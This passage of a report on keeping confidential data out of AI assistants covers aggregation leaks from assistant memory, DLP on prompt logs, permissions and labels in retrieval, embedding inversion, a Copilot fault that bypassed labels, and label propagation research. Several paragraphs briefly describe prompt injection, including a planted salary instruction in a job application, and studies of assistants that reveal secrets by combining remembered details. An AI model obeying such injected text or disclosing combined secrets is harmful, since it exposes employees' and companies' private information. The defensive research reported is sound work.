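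Other models of that time leaked more or left out more of what the recipient needed. Over five runs, Claude Sonnet 4 leaked 44.4% of details and conveyed 59.1% of the necessary ones, while GPT-4o leaked 14.8% and conveyed 43.9%. Stricter privacy instructions made GPT-5 leak less but also convey less. GPT-5's score may be inflated because it supplied the labels for what was appropriate.

The leaks in *CIMemories* go to many recipients, and each leaked detail was inappropriate by itself. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the harder case, in which no single conversation contains the secret. In one of their examples, a user mentions the date of an appointment, later the code used to book it, and later still a directory entry showing that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. The user then asks for a packing list.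 The assistant doesn't need to mention counselling, but it now has all the information it would need to reveal it.

The study included 288 such cases. For each one, three models had to agree that no single conversation revealed the secret, and at least two had to recover it from the full history. A case counted as disclosed if at least two of three answers stated the whole secret: who, what service, where and when. When a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote the answers, disclosure rates across six memory systems ranged from 5.9% to 13.9%. The rate was 22.9% when the model had the complete history and zero when it had none.

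The links between facts mattered as well as the facts themselves. In 207 cases, Yang and colleagues replaced the names and reference codes that connected one record to another, but left the service, place and date readable. Disclosures with the memory system MemGPT fell from 15.0% to 1.9%. Ordinary DLP detectors look for sensitive values, so they would have rated the records the same before and after the change.

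They also tried five defences, with these results for a memory system called A-Mem:

| Defence | Cases disclosed (13.9% before) | Tasks completed (about 20% before) |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy instruction in the prompt | 13.2% | 20.2% |
| Masking or generalising personal values | 0% | 5.2% |
| Replacing shared names and codes | 5.6% | 19.2% |
| Fetching only one record | 0% | 13.2% |
| Second model filters the answer | 0% | 27.8% |

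The filter looks best, but its gain in completed tasks came mainly from tasks that required the answer to omit unrelated personal details. It also received a description of what each task permitted, which a company would have to write for its own tasks. All the models that wrote answers were small, with at most 31 billion parameters, and the cases were synthetic. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a current commercial assistant would do this.

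### How much DLP would have to read

DLP that inspects single prompts would pass all three of the company's. The obvious remedy is to inspect more of them together.

| What the software reads together | What it could catch | What the company has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | A prompt that states the closure | Nothing extra |
| One conversation | One person who asks all three questions in a sitting | The text until the conversation ends |
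| One user over 30 days | One person who spreads the questions over several weeks | A month of that employee's prompts |
| All users over 30 days | The secretary, the property manager and the clerk | A month of everybody's prompts, searchable together |

Only the last row covers the example, because three different people sent the prompts. Inspecting sessions or users is better suited to catching one employee who collects information in small pieces.

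Even if the software reads all the prompts together, it needs a rule for what to look for. The company's 100,000 prompts a day form about 167 trillion possible sets of three, too many to test. A rule that looked for this plant's name near "lease" and "severance" would reveal the closure to every DLP administrator. A safer rule would apply to any site and alert a senior manager if a question about ending the lease and a visit by an employment lawyer occur within 30 days. That rule would match two of the three prompts but miss the severance question, which names no site and is connected to the others only by the number 40.

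Thirty days of traffic comes to 3 million prompts. At 8 kilobytes each, that is 24 gigabytes, which costs very little to store. But a log of those prompts is the very collection the company feared. Under the high-water mark, a log of internal prompts would be rated internal, although an analyst could discover the closure by searching it. The log should be restricted, with few readers and a short retention period. Even then, a court could order the company to produce it.

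Keeping a record of prompts also puts employees' privacy at risk. People tell assistants a good deal about themselves, and a model could infer from a month of one person's prompts that they are ill or pregnant, even if they have told nobody at work. The GDPR's stricter rules for health data may cover such inferences. If there is a works council, it will probably want a say in whether the employer keeps such a record at all.

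The company can reduce this drawback because the closure rule connects prompts by site and works without the writers' names. It could store the site, topic and date, and discard the text and the employee's name. That record would be useless against an employee who gathers secrets piece by piece, so a company that also worries about this threat would have to decide whether it justifies tracking individuals. Monitoring only the people on a restricted document's access list would be a reasonable compromise.

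Keeping the pieces apart may be easier than detecting when someone combines them. An assistant with a separate memory for each user would never put the three prompts together. But separate memories wouldn't stop a curious employee from questioning several assistants in turn. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies this situation with agents that each hold one harmless part of a secret. Having each agent reason about what the questioner might be after reduced leaks but interfered more with ordinary work. Letting the agents consult each other before answering gave a better balance between preventing leaks and getting ordinary work done.

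The chief operating officer could also apply the keystone principle to the work itself by having the property manager and the payroll clerk send their questions to the self-hosted model, with a restricted log. Two more people would then know that something restricted was going on. But the ordinary log would contain only the hotel booking, which raises a reader's estimate of the probability of the closure from 1% to 7%.

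## What happens to labels when a model retrieves documents?

In retrieval-augmented generation, an assistant fetches passages from company documents to answer a question. The closure memo's label and access-control list are attached to the file, but the assistant works with passages copied out of it. Those protections carry over only if somebody has set up the system to copy them too.

### From file to prompt

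Software prepares the documents in advance, stores the result in a search index, and then searches that index for every question. The memo goes through six steps:

| Step | What happens to the memo | What happens to its label and access-control list |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | An indexer, a program with broad reading rights, reads the file | Both stay behind unless the indexer collects them as separate fields |
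| Splitting | The software cuts the text into passages, often a few hundred words long | Each passage needs its own copy of both |
| Embedding | A model turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers | The vector contains neither, so the index has to store them beside it |
| Searching | The software turns the question into a vector and finds the nearest passages | Both can exclude passages, if the search applies them |
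| Ranking | A second model may reorder the results | Neither affects the order |
| Prompting | The application pastes the best passages into the prompt | Neither restricts the model, which receives plain text |

Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness between a question's vector *q* and a passage's vector *p* is

similarity = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|).

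A question such as "Is anything changing at the plant this spring?" can therefore retrieve the memo even if the two share few words. The formula does not depend on who is asking, so permissions need a separate check.

Microsoft (2026) describes a common mistake in copying documents into the index. Developers let the indexing application read every site in the organisation's SharePoint, which is Microsoft's document store. If the application doesn't also copy each file's permissions, anyone who can use the assistant may be able to read files from all of those sites.

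### Labels on passages

A passage normally inherits the tier of its whole document, so a harmless paragraph about the plant's history is restricted because the memo is. Labelling each passage by its own content would let the assistant use more text. But it would rely on detectors that perform poorly on free text, and it would not account for what several harmless passages reveal together, so inheritance is the safer default for restricted documents.

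In Azure AI Search, a Microsoft service for building assistants that retrieve documents, the developer has to write a mapping that copies each document's label to all its passages. Microsoft warns that the search will not filter passages correctly without this mapping. The developer also has to turn on label support when creating the index, because the setting cannot be changed later.

As of March 2026, Microsoft did not support applying both labels and access-control lists in one index of SharePoint files. The access-control list would be the better choice for the memo, because a label gives access to everyone who has reading rights under it. If the company has a single restricted label, an executive cleared for merger papers could retrieve the closure plan. A separate label with a code name for the closure project would also work.

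A retrieved passage has no label to inherit if its file is unlabelled. SharePoint can give files a default label, but Redmond (2026), in *Auto-Label Policy puts Sensitivity Labels on Files at Rest*, explains that older files stay unlabelled if nobody has edited them since the administrator chose the default. Microsoft's new policy for labelling such files covers only ten sites, and each organisation can have only one such policy. Labelling the site doesn't help either, because, according to Microsoft, files don't inherit the label of the site or team that holds them.

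A rule based on detected content could cover some unlabelled files. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans such a rule for its Cowork assistant. The rule would keep unlabelled files and emails out of answers if Microsoft's software had already classified them as sensitive. Microsoft expects to release it in January 2027.

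### Permissions that are out of date

An index stores document permissions as they were when the indexer last ran. Suppose the chief operating officer removes a deputy from the memo's access list at nine in the morning, and the indexer next runs at midnight. For 15 hours the deputy can't open the memo but can still ask the assistant about it. Label changes are delayed in the same way. Microsoft says that if the owner raises a file from confidential to restricted, the search keeps using the old label until the next run, and that a failed run makes the delay longer.

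If the indexer runs every *T* hours, a change made at a random moment waits *T*/2 hours on average for the next run. The average wait is 12 hours with nightly runs and two and a half minutes with runs every five minutes, the shortest interval Azure AI Search allows.

Granting access through groups can shorten the delay. The index stores which groups may read a file, but Azure AI Search looks up the user's group memberships when the user searches, according to Microsoft. If the memo's list names a "closure team" group, removing the deputy from that group should take effect much sooner than removing the deputy's own name from the file.

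A company can also avoid copying the files. SharePoint has a retrieval service that searches them where they are stored, so their existing permissions and labels apply. Microsoft charges separately for this service and recommends an index instead for customers who need to rank results from several sources together.

### What a vector gives away

It is a mistake to treat a vector store as less sensitive than the documents it was built from. Its vectors look like meaningless lists of numbers, but inversion studies have recovered text from them. Song and Raghunathan, in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (2020), recovered 50% to 70% of the words in a text, though not their order.

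*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to recover a text's wording from its embedding vector. The software generates a candidate text, computes its vector, compares that with the target vector and corrects the text, repeating this many times. It reproduced 92% of 32-token texts (about one long sentence each) exactly and recovered full names from clinical notes. It was less exact on longer passages, and the attacker had to be able to run the same embedding model.

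In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated vectors from an unknown model into the vector space of a known one. They could then infer sensitive facts about the underlying documents, but could not reliably recover the exact words.

The sentence "The plant closes on 14 March, with the loss of 40 jobs" is shorter than 32 tokens. The memo's vectors and any backup of the index should therefore have the memo's tier. The embedding model is also a destination for the memo. If an outside service computes the vectors, it receives the whole memo before anyone asks a question.

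### Files that were open but hard to find

Oversharing means that more people can open a file than need to. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who can read a document library because somebody added a project group to it three years ago. The library also holds board papers labelled Highly Confidential. When the analyst asks Copilot about the latest quarter, it returns a summary of the board papers because the analyst has permission to read them.

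That permission was wrong before Copilot, but it did little harm as long as the analyst had no reason to look in the library. Similarly, a draft of the closure memo might sit for weeks in a folder open to all staff without anyone finding it. Once the assistant searches that folder, anyone who asks about the plant's spring plans may get the answer.

Microsoft says that generative AI amplifies the risk of oversharing, but gives no figure for how often it happens. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, calls the lack of guardrails when Copilot launched "staggering". A company can measure its own exposure by sampling restricted files and comparing the number of people who can open each one with the number its owner would approve. This doesn't require any AI and would show whether the assistant is safe to switch on.

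Correcting thousands of permissions takes time. Meanwhile, an administrator can use SharePoint's Restricted Content Discovery feature to hide whole sites from Copilot. The files become hard to find again, but the same people can still open them until the permissions are corrected.

### Filtering before the search, after it, or inside the model

A filter applied before the search excludes passages the user may not see. In Azure AI Search, the application sends the user's identity with the question. The service looks up the user's groups and storage roles, and searches only passages whose permissions match at least one of them. The model never receives the other passages, as with Privacy Conductor's gate.

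How the filter handles failures matters as much as the rule it applies. If Azure AI Search can't check permissions, it returns an error rather than unfiltered results. But two preview versions from 2025 returned every document when an application with valid credentials omitted the user's identity. Since Microsoft changed this in November 2025, a search without a user's identity no longer returns protected content.

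A filter applied after the search discards any passages the user isn't allowed to read. This is easier to add to an existing system, but it can leave the user with too few passages. If the search returns ten passages and the user may read three of them, only those three remain, even though the index may hold many other useful passages that the user could read. The application also handles the forbidden passages before discarding them, so they may end up in its logs.

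The third option gives the model everything and controls what it writes. In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to do this on medical, financial, logistics and personnel records. They set four permission levels for each role. At a low level, for example, the model was allowed to describe a patient's symptoms but not give the patient's name. They counted a leak whenever an answer contained a forbidden value.

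| Method | Leaks, Llama 3.1 8B | F1 on permitted facts | Leaks, Qwen2.5 7B | F1 on permitted facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission rules at all | 96.8% | 85.3% | 97.0% | 77.3% |
| Rules written in the prompt | 9.0% | 83.2% | 42.2% | 53.8% |
| ControlNet, an earlier method | 1.0% | 61.6% | 17.7% | 61.7% |
| PERMIT | 0.0% | 82.8% | 2.5% | 80.4% |

The 97% leak rate comes from a baseline in which nobody told the model about permissions, so it just answered the question. That figure doesn't measure how often written rules fail. With written rules, the model leaked far less often, but a 9% leak rate is still too high for restricted records, and a 42% rate makes the rules useless.

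PERMIT changes the model's internal state instead of its instructions. Sun and colleagues first compared the state with and without a permission rule in the prompt. The difference lay mostly along a few directions. In Qwen, 13 dimensions out of 3,584 accounted for 80% of it. PERMIT learns a set of 32 such directions and adjusts the state *h* only along them:

*z* = *Rh*
*h*′ = *h* + *αR*ᵀ(*Wz* + *b* − *z*).

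Here *R* projects the state onto the 32 directions, *W* and *b* are learned separately for each permission level, and *α* sets the strength of the adjustment. The model's own parameters do not change. The model still leaks if *α* is too low, and it also withholds facts the user is allowed to see if *α* is too high. A value of about 0.5 gave the best balance.

Prompt injection places an instruction to ignore the model's rules in a request or a retrieved document. It raised Llama's leak rate to 14% with written rules and to 1% with PERMIT.

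The leak test looks for matching strings, so it misses paraphrases, and the true leak rates may be higher. Both models are small and date from 2024, and newer ones probably follow written rules better. PERMIT also needs access to the model's internal state, so a company could use it on a self-hosted model but not on one it reaches through a provider's API. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and recommend using PERMIT in addition to ordinary access control.

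That seems right for the closure memo, which a filter before the search should keep from everyone not on the memo's list. Control inside the model is more useful for files that a user is allowed to read only in part, such as a personnel file.

### How Copilot treats labelled files

Microsoft 365 Copilot searches with the user's permissions. As Bertram points out, those permissions don't determine whether the model should process a file, and neither does the label's name. Copilot can read a file marked Highly Confidential unless the label also encrypts it or an administrator has written a rule about it.

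Encryption can grant separate rights to view a file (VIEW) and to copy text from it (EXTRACT), and Copilot needs both to summarise the file. For a reader on the memo's list, the usual results are:

| Protection on the memo | What Copilot can return |
|---|---|
| Label only | A summary |
| Label with encryption that grants VIEW and EXTRACT | A summary |
| Label with encryption that grants VIEW only | A link to the file |
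| Label and a DLP rule against processing by Copilot | A citation of the file, without its content |
| Double Key Encryption, where the company holds one of two keys | Nothing |

The company in the example blocks restricted data in its enterprise account, so if Copilot is that account, the memo needs one of the last three protections. Encryption that withholds the EXTRACT right applies wherever the file goes, but it also stops the company's lawyer from copying a paragraph into the formal notice. A DLP rule affects only Copilot, so the lawyer could still copy the paragraph. Whoever encrypts a file always keeps the EXTRACT right, so encryption would not stop Copilot from summarising the memo for the chief operating officer. The DLP rule should stop it.

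A citation can also disclose sensitive information. A file named "Plant closure 14 March" reveals the plan even when Copilot leaves out the content. Copilot cites only files that the user may open, so this is harmless when only the intended readers have access. But if the memo is in an overshared folder, the citation shows the wrong person where to find it. A neutral file name is an easy precaution.

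The DLP rule has several gaps, which Microsoft lists in its documentation:

- It does not check the content of files that a user uploads with a prompt.
- It covers only emails sent since 1 January 2025.
- It does not cover calendar invitations.

The DLP rule that blocks Copilot from processing labeled files used to cover only files in SharePoint and OneDrive, because Copilot looked up the label through the file's web address. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) describes a change that has Word, Excel and PowerPoint pass the label on directly, so the rule also works for files on a laptop. Microsoft scheduled this change for April and May 2026.

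Microsoft says a policy change can take up to four hours to reach Copilot, but *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working* (Redmond, 2026) found that some policies took far longer, including one to keep external email out of Copilot. Administrators should therefore test a new rule before relying on it. Since July 2026, users have seen a standard message when a policy keeps content out of an answer (Microsoft, 2026), which makes the test results easier to interpret.

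Other Microsoft assistants follow different rules. Channel Agent answers questions in a Teams channel, where all members can read the reply. It checks only the permissions of the person who asked, and DLP rules can't stop it from summarising a labelled file. If a manager on the memo's list asked it about the closure, the whole channel could learn the answer. Microsoft warns the asker of this risk and lets administrators turn the agent off.

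### The Copilot fault of January 2026

In January 2026 a fault caused Copilot Chat to summarise emails that labels and DLP rules should have excluded. It affected messages in Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324 and blamed a "code issue". Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) dates the first customer reports to 21 January and Microsoft's advisory to 3 February.

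Microsoft found the cause and began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the problem, according to The Stack, but was still monitoring the rollout on 19 February. It has not said clearly whether the fault began on 21 January or earlier. The first alert described the fault only as Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages", and attracted little attention until the news site BleepingComputer reported it two weeks later.

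Microsoft said in its defence that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". Copilot had returned emails only to the people who wrote them. England's National Health Service (NHS), whose support site listed the fault, gave BBC News a similar account. According to GMX, the NHS said that the processed emails stayed with their creators and that no patient information had been exposed.

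Freestone (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails*, calls this defence true but irrelevant. The customers' rules barred the AI from processing the emails, no matter who was asking. Microsoft conceded part of this when it said that Copilot should exclude protected content, but it also said its data protection policies had "remained intact". That claim is hard to accept, because the DLP rule had failed to stop the processing it was meant to prevent.

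The direct harm was probably small if Microsoft's account is right, but a bar on processing is useful even when the user wrote the email. Suppose the chief operating officer emails the memo to the works council's lawyer and later asks Copilot to summarise the week's correspondence. The summary mentions the closure, and the chief operating officer forwards it to a secretary without reading it closely. The secretary now knows the plan, although nobody opened a file without permission. A company may also have promised a client that no AI system will process its documents, and the fault would have broken that promise even if nobody read the summary.

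Freestone's larger complaint is that one supplier provided both the AI and its controls on one platform, so customers had no independent way to notice the failure. Freestone is an executive at Kiteworks, which sells separate controls of this kind. The point about a single platform is sound, but a separate control can have its own faults, and its supplier may also handle the text.

Customers can get some independent assurance more cheaply by running their own tests. To check the repaired rule, Microsoft 365 for IT Pros sent an email labeled Confidential about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the content. A company could put similar test messages in every type of folder and ask Copilot about them daily. Asking about a test message in Sent Items would have revealed the January fault on the first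 day of testing.

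## Which tier should generated text carry?

A manager authorized to read the restricted closure memo asks the assistant how much notice an employee with twelve years' service is due. The search returns a page of the severance policy, which is internal, and two paragraphs of the memo. The answer, "twelve weeks", comes from the policy alone. If the manager wants to forward it to a colleague, the company's software has to classify the answer as internal or restricted. It does this by label propagation, which gives an output a tier based on the tiers of its inputs.

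### The join of the inputs

The cautious rule dates from the 1970s, when computer scientists were designing military systems. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, starts with a set of security classes and a relation between them. A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B. On the company's scale, public → internal → confidential → restricted. Text that combines information from A and B belongs to the class A ⊕ B, called their join or least upper bound. Two conditions define it:

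- A → A ⊕ B and B → A ⊕ B, so both inputs may flow into the result.
- If A → C and B → C, then A ⊕ B → C, so the join is no higher than it needs to be.

A lattice is an ordered set in which every pair of classes has a least upper bound, called the join, and a greatest lower bound. On a single scale of tiers, the join of two tiers is the higher one. This is the same result as the high-water mark, so the answer about notice would be restricted.

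The lattice also works for labels that don't form a single scale. In one of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and a text that draws on medical and financial records may go only where both kinds are allowed. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses lists of readers as labels. The join of two labels is the intersection of their lists, because only people who may read both documents may read a text derived from both.

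In 1973, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the research organisation MITRE had already written rules that enforce such an order. As Denning describes their system, each running program *p* has a clearance. It may read from *a* only if *a* → *p*, and write to *b* only if *p* → *b*, which is usually summarised as "no read up, no write down". Information can then pass through *p* from *a* to *b* only if *a* → *p* → *b*. Sandhu's tutorial *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (1993) presents Denning's axioms as the theory behind models of this kind.

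Under these rules, an assistant with a fixed restricted clearance could read the memo but couldn't post a lunch invitation in an internal channel. Denning's model also allows a program's class to depend on what it has read so far, so an assistant could start each conversation at public and rise to restricted when the memo enters the prompt. It would then stay at restricted, because the application resends the earlier turns each time, and the manager would have to start a new conversation to return to public.

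Labelling an answer with the join of its inputs' tiers is safe because the software doesn't need to interpret the answer. If a restricted memo is among the inputs, the answer is restricted whether the model copies the memo, paraphrases it or draws a conclusion from it. DLP detectors can't give the same protection because they miss many paraphrases. The join is safe only if the inputs are labelled correctly, since an unlabelled copy of the memo wouldn't raise the answer's tier.

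Denning points out that raising an object's class can also disclose information, since the object may disappear from a user's view and the user can learn from its removal. Suppose the whole team can read a page about the plant's spring schedule. The manager adds a paragraph drafted from the memo, the page becomes restricted, and the team can no longer open it. They haven't read the paragraph, but they now know that something secret affects the spring schedule.

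### Label creep

The join overstates sensitivity whenever the model receives a passage and doesn't use it. As a model draws on more sources, labels therefore become needlessly restrictive. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) use the older term "label creep" for this problem in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*.

If a share *p* of passages is restricted and the search retrieves *k* of them independently, then

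share of answers that become restricted = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| Passages retrieved | 1% of passages restricted | 5% of passages restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |

With 20 passages and 5% restricted, 64% of answers become restricted, even if none of them used a restricted passage.

Real searches don't retrieve passages independently. A question about the plant may return five passages of the memo, while a question about the canteen returns none, so the true share would probably be lower. A permission filter also keeps restricted passages away from most employees, so label creep mainly affects people with wide access, such as the chief operating officer.

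More new answers become restricted when people save earlier ones to the search index. If saved answers make up a tenth of the index and 64% of them are restricted, the restricted share of the index rises from 5% to about 11%, and 90% of new answers based on 20 passages become restricted. Treating every unlabelled document as restricted, as Siddiqui and colleagues suggest for safety, would speed up this increase in a company with many unlabelled files.

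*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined calls to language models in open-source programs from 2,103 families of repositories and found that 12% to 14% of the values inserted into prompts never reached the output. That share is modest, but a programmer had chosen each of those values for its purpose. When a search returns 20 passages for a one-line answer, many more probably go unused.

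### Writing the answer again from fewer inputs

Siddiqui and colleagues drop the labels of inputs that the answer didn't need. For the question about notice, their method works like this:

1. The model writes an answer from all the passages. The join of their labels is restricted.
2. The software leaves out the memo's two paragraphs and calculates how likely the model would be to write the same answer from the internal passages alone.
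3. If the answer is nearly as likely as before, the software accepts the lower tier, and then tries any tier below it.
4. The model writes a new answer from the remaining passages only. The manager receives this second answer, labelled internal.

The test in step 2 uses perplexity, a measure of how much a text surprises the model. With *U* as the negative of perplexity, the lower tier passes if

*U*(answer, given all passages) − *U*(answer, given passages up to that tier) ≤ *λ*.

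The developer chooses the tolerance *λ*, and the results depend heavily on it.

The guarantee comes from step 4. The second answer can't contain anything from the memo, because the model didn't have the memo when writing it. If the test in step 2 is wrong, or a malicious document has misled the model, the answer gets worse but still doesn't leak the memo. The user's question and the conversation history need labels too, since the model still receives them.

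The choice of label still leaks a little information. Denning calls this an implicit flow, in which information passes through a decision instead of a copy. If the answer to "Is the plant's schedule changing?" is labeled restricted, anyone who sees the label can guess that a restricted document contradicts the internal ones.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method with Llama 2 models from 2023. In one test, 647 questions about pairs of news articles allowed a lower label. The method found it for 57% of them with the smaller model and 39% with the larger. With the smaller model, 23% of the lowered labels were too low for the original answer, so the second answer lacked an article it needed. In another test, 20 conversations with an agent allowed a lower label, and the method found 17 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger. Asking the models which inputs they had used found only 9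 with the smaller model and 16 with the larger. Both tests used labels for trustworthiness, not confidentiality, though the method treats the two alike.

With four tiers, the method adds at most three checks and a second answer. If every project has its own list of readers, the number of combinations to check can grow exponentially with the number of documents. An attacker can also plant distracting documents that stop the label from improving. This makes the output less useful but doesn't leak anything.

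Siddiqui and colleagues also mention an option that takes much less work. If the user knows in advance where the text will go, the system can search only documents up to that tier. For an email to all staff, the assistant would search internal and public documents and never retrieve the memo. The company should do this wherever it can, and keep the longer method for cases like the manager's, where the user decides later to forward the answer.

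The longer method also adjusts to announcements. Once the company publishes the closing date in a press release, the model can write the answer from the press release alone, so the answer becomes public without anyone relabeling the memo.

### Hiding content from the planner

An agent that takes many steps needs labels on its intermediate results as well as its final answer. Costa and colleagues built FIDES, a system that tracks a label for each value an agent handles. The agent's planner uses a model to choose the next tool. If a tool returns data with a higher label than the conversation's, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

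Suppose the chief operating officer asks an agent to send the company's employment lawyer a summary of the memo, and then to invite all staff to the summer party.

1. The agent fetches the memo, and FIDES stores it in a variable.
2. A separate model, which can't use any tools, reads the variable and writes the summary. FIDES stores the summary in a second variable with the memo's label.
3. The planner tells the email tool to send the second variable to the lawyer. The software checks that the lawyer is one of the memo's permitted readers, and sends it.
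4. The conversation never contained the memo's text, so the planner is still free to email all staff about the party.

With an ordinary agent, the memo would be in the conversation after the first step, and the same check would block the invitation.

Sometimes the planner needs a fact from the hidden text to choose its next step. The separate model can then return a yes or no, or one item from a fixed list. FIDES records this limit in the label, and a company can write a policy that allows such short answers out while blocking free text. The limit works well against prompt injection, because an attacker can't fit an instruction into a yes or no, but it protects secrets less well. A single yes to "Does the plant close this spring?" reveals the closure, and nine yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any date in the year.

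FIDES guarantees what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, which means restricted data can't flow directly to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. Data can still leak through implicit flows. For example, if the agent books a lawyer only when the memo confirms the closure, anyone who sees the booking learns of the planned closure. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would mean blocking almost every visible action once the agent has read restricted data.

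FIDES was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. With GPT-4o and no label checks, an ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks, averaged over the four settings. Turning the checks on cut this to 42%. FIDES completed 50% with the same checks, an 8-point lead that grew to 16 points with OpenAI's o1. The checks stopped every prompt injection with either agent. These figures are only indirect evidence for tiers, because the test hid untrusted data, but not confidential data, in variables.

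### Measuring what the answer used

Two methods from 2026 leave the answer as it is and estimate which inputs influenced it.

Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, make a tiny change to a passage's embedding, its numerical representation inside the model, and measure how far the probabilities of the next word move. They treat the model as a noisy channel and calculate

flow = ½ log₂ det(*I* + *τAA*ᵀ) bits.

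The matrix *A* describes how strongly the output responds to changes in the passage, *τ* sets the size of the changes, and *I* is the identity matrix. A passage with no effect has a flow of zero. In one example, a job application contained a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. The flow into the recommendation was 82 bits from that instruction, 27 bits from the employer's own hiring criteria and 16 bits from the rest. A company could set a threshold and let the answer inherit only the tier labels of passages whose flow exceeds it.

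Štorek and colleagues proved that their estimate is an upper bound on the information that flows, and checked the proof by computer. The bound applies only to small changes around the actual prompt. On three benchmarks of prompt injection and privacy leaks, the method found nearly all harmful flows. Combined with a small model that judged the passages it selected, the method matched or beat GPT-5.5 at less than an eightieth of the cost. Flows measured on a small open model also carried over to models up to 200 times larger, so a company could use the method for a model it reaches only through an API.

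Xu and colleagues found a weakness in this approach. If the memo makes the model 99.9% certain that the answer to "Is the plant closing?" is yes, a tiny change to the memo leaves the model just as certain. The measured flow is then close to zero even though the memo decided the answer. This doesn't contradict the proof, which doesn't cover larger changes such as removing the memo. The weakness matters in practice because confident answers are common. For one in five outputs of the model Qwen3-8B, all the alternatives together had a probability below 1%.

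Xu and colleagues' own tool, Sightline, examines attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text. It runs a recorded request through the model once and measures how strongly each part of the mechanism read each input. A model can read an input without using it, so Sightline is trained on labelled examples to recognise the patterns that indicate use. Xu and colleagues then set its threshold on separate examples so that it misses no more than a chosen share of the inputs that were used.

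In a test on 19,672 input-output pairs from programs it had not seen, the method missed about 1% of the real flows with the limit set at 1%. It removed 44% to 66% of the false flows, depending on the model, or 1.6 to 2.6 times as many as the best rival method. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of the labels that came from unused inputs. Each request took at most a fifth of a second.

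The 1% limit is an average, and it holds only if new requests resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Questions about a restricted memo may look different from calls in open-source programs, so the company would need its own labelled examples. A miss is also more serious than in Siddiqui and colleagues' method, because Sightline removes the label and leaves the text unchanged. If 1,000 answers a day really used a restricted passage, about ten would go out with too low a tier. The company could avoid this by using Sightline only to choose which passages to drop, then having the model write the answer again without them.

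*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, several American universities and other companies, describes label propagation through a model as an open problem. Models mix all their inputs, so for now a system can safely assume only that the output carries every input's label. The evidence supports this view. GIF's bound covers only small changes, and Sightline's covers an average. Regeneration and FIDES offer firmer guarantees because they control what the model receives before it writes, instead of trying to trace anything through it. This is also the better approach for restricted documents.

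### When Copilot's output inherits a label

Microsoft uses the join, with exceptions. According to Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels*, labels don't apply directly to prompts or responses, and how output is labelled depends on the app. When Copilot creates new content from labelled files, the content takes the label with the highest priority number, which the administrator assigns. In Microsoft's example, a proposal that draws on a Highly Confidential financial analysis and a Confidential brief becomes Highly Confidential. Collab365's *Copilot-generated files now inherit sensitivity labels* (2026) reports that the July 2026 release notes describe the same rule for files that Copilot generates.

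An inherited label replaces any lower one on the document, even one a person chose, but never a higher one. If Copilot can't apply the label, for example because the document is read-only, it rightly doesn't insert the text.

Microsoft also lists sources from which Copilot's output does not inherit a label:

| Source | Result |
|---|---|
| Teams meeting or chat with its own label | Copilot doesn't recognise the label, and people can copy the text freely |
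| Date, time and recipients of a labelled meeting invitation | Copilot Chat returns them without the label |
| Data from outside systems, reached through a connector | Copilot Chat doesn't recognise their labels or encryption |
| File whose author chose the encryption permissions | Copilot doesn't put the content into a new document |

The first exception matters most for the closure. The executives may discuss the plan in a labelled Teams meeting and ask Copilot to summarize the meeting chat. If one of them pastes the summary into a Word document, the document doesn't inherit the label. The exception for invitations is smaller but could still reveal the plan. If asked "What meetings do I have on Monday?", Copilot lists the meeting with the employment lawyer without a label.

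Priority numbers also rank labels on a single scale, even when their lists of readers can't be ranked. Suppose the closure project and a merger have separate labels with different readers, and the merger label has the higher number. A document that Copilot drafts from both projects takes the merger label, so everyone cleared for the merger could open it, including people who aren't allowed to know about the closure. Under the join of the two labels, only people on both lists could read it. A company that uses project labels should therefore check any document that draws on two projects.

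Other Microsoft assistants vary. According to Microsoft, Copilot Cowork displays the highest label of the data used in the chat, and new content inherits a label. Agents that customers build in Copilot Studio show the highest label of the content behind each response, though Microsoft describes this as a preview feature. *Sensitivity Labels and Copilot Content Classification*, a guide for financial firms, instead says that such an agent takes the highest label among all its connected sources. If so, an agent connected to the memo would be restricted even when someone asked it about the canteen. Microsoft's account is the better guide to its own product, but a company can check with one test.

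Agents that a company programs itself do not apply labels to generated text automatically. Microsoft warns that without an explicit requirement, each development team decides whether a summary inherits its sources' labels and which label applies when those labels differ.

### Lowering a tier

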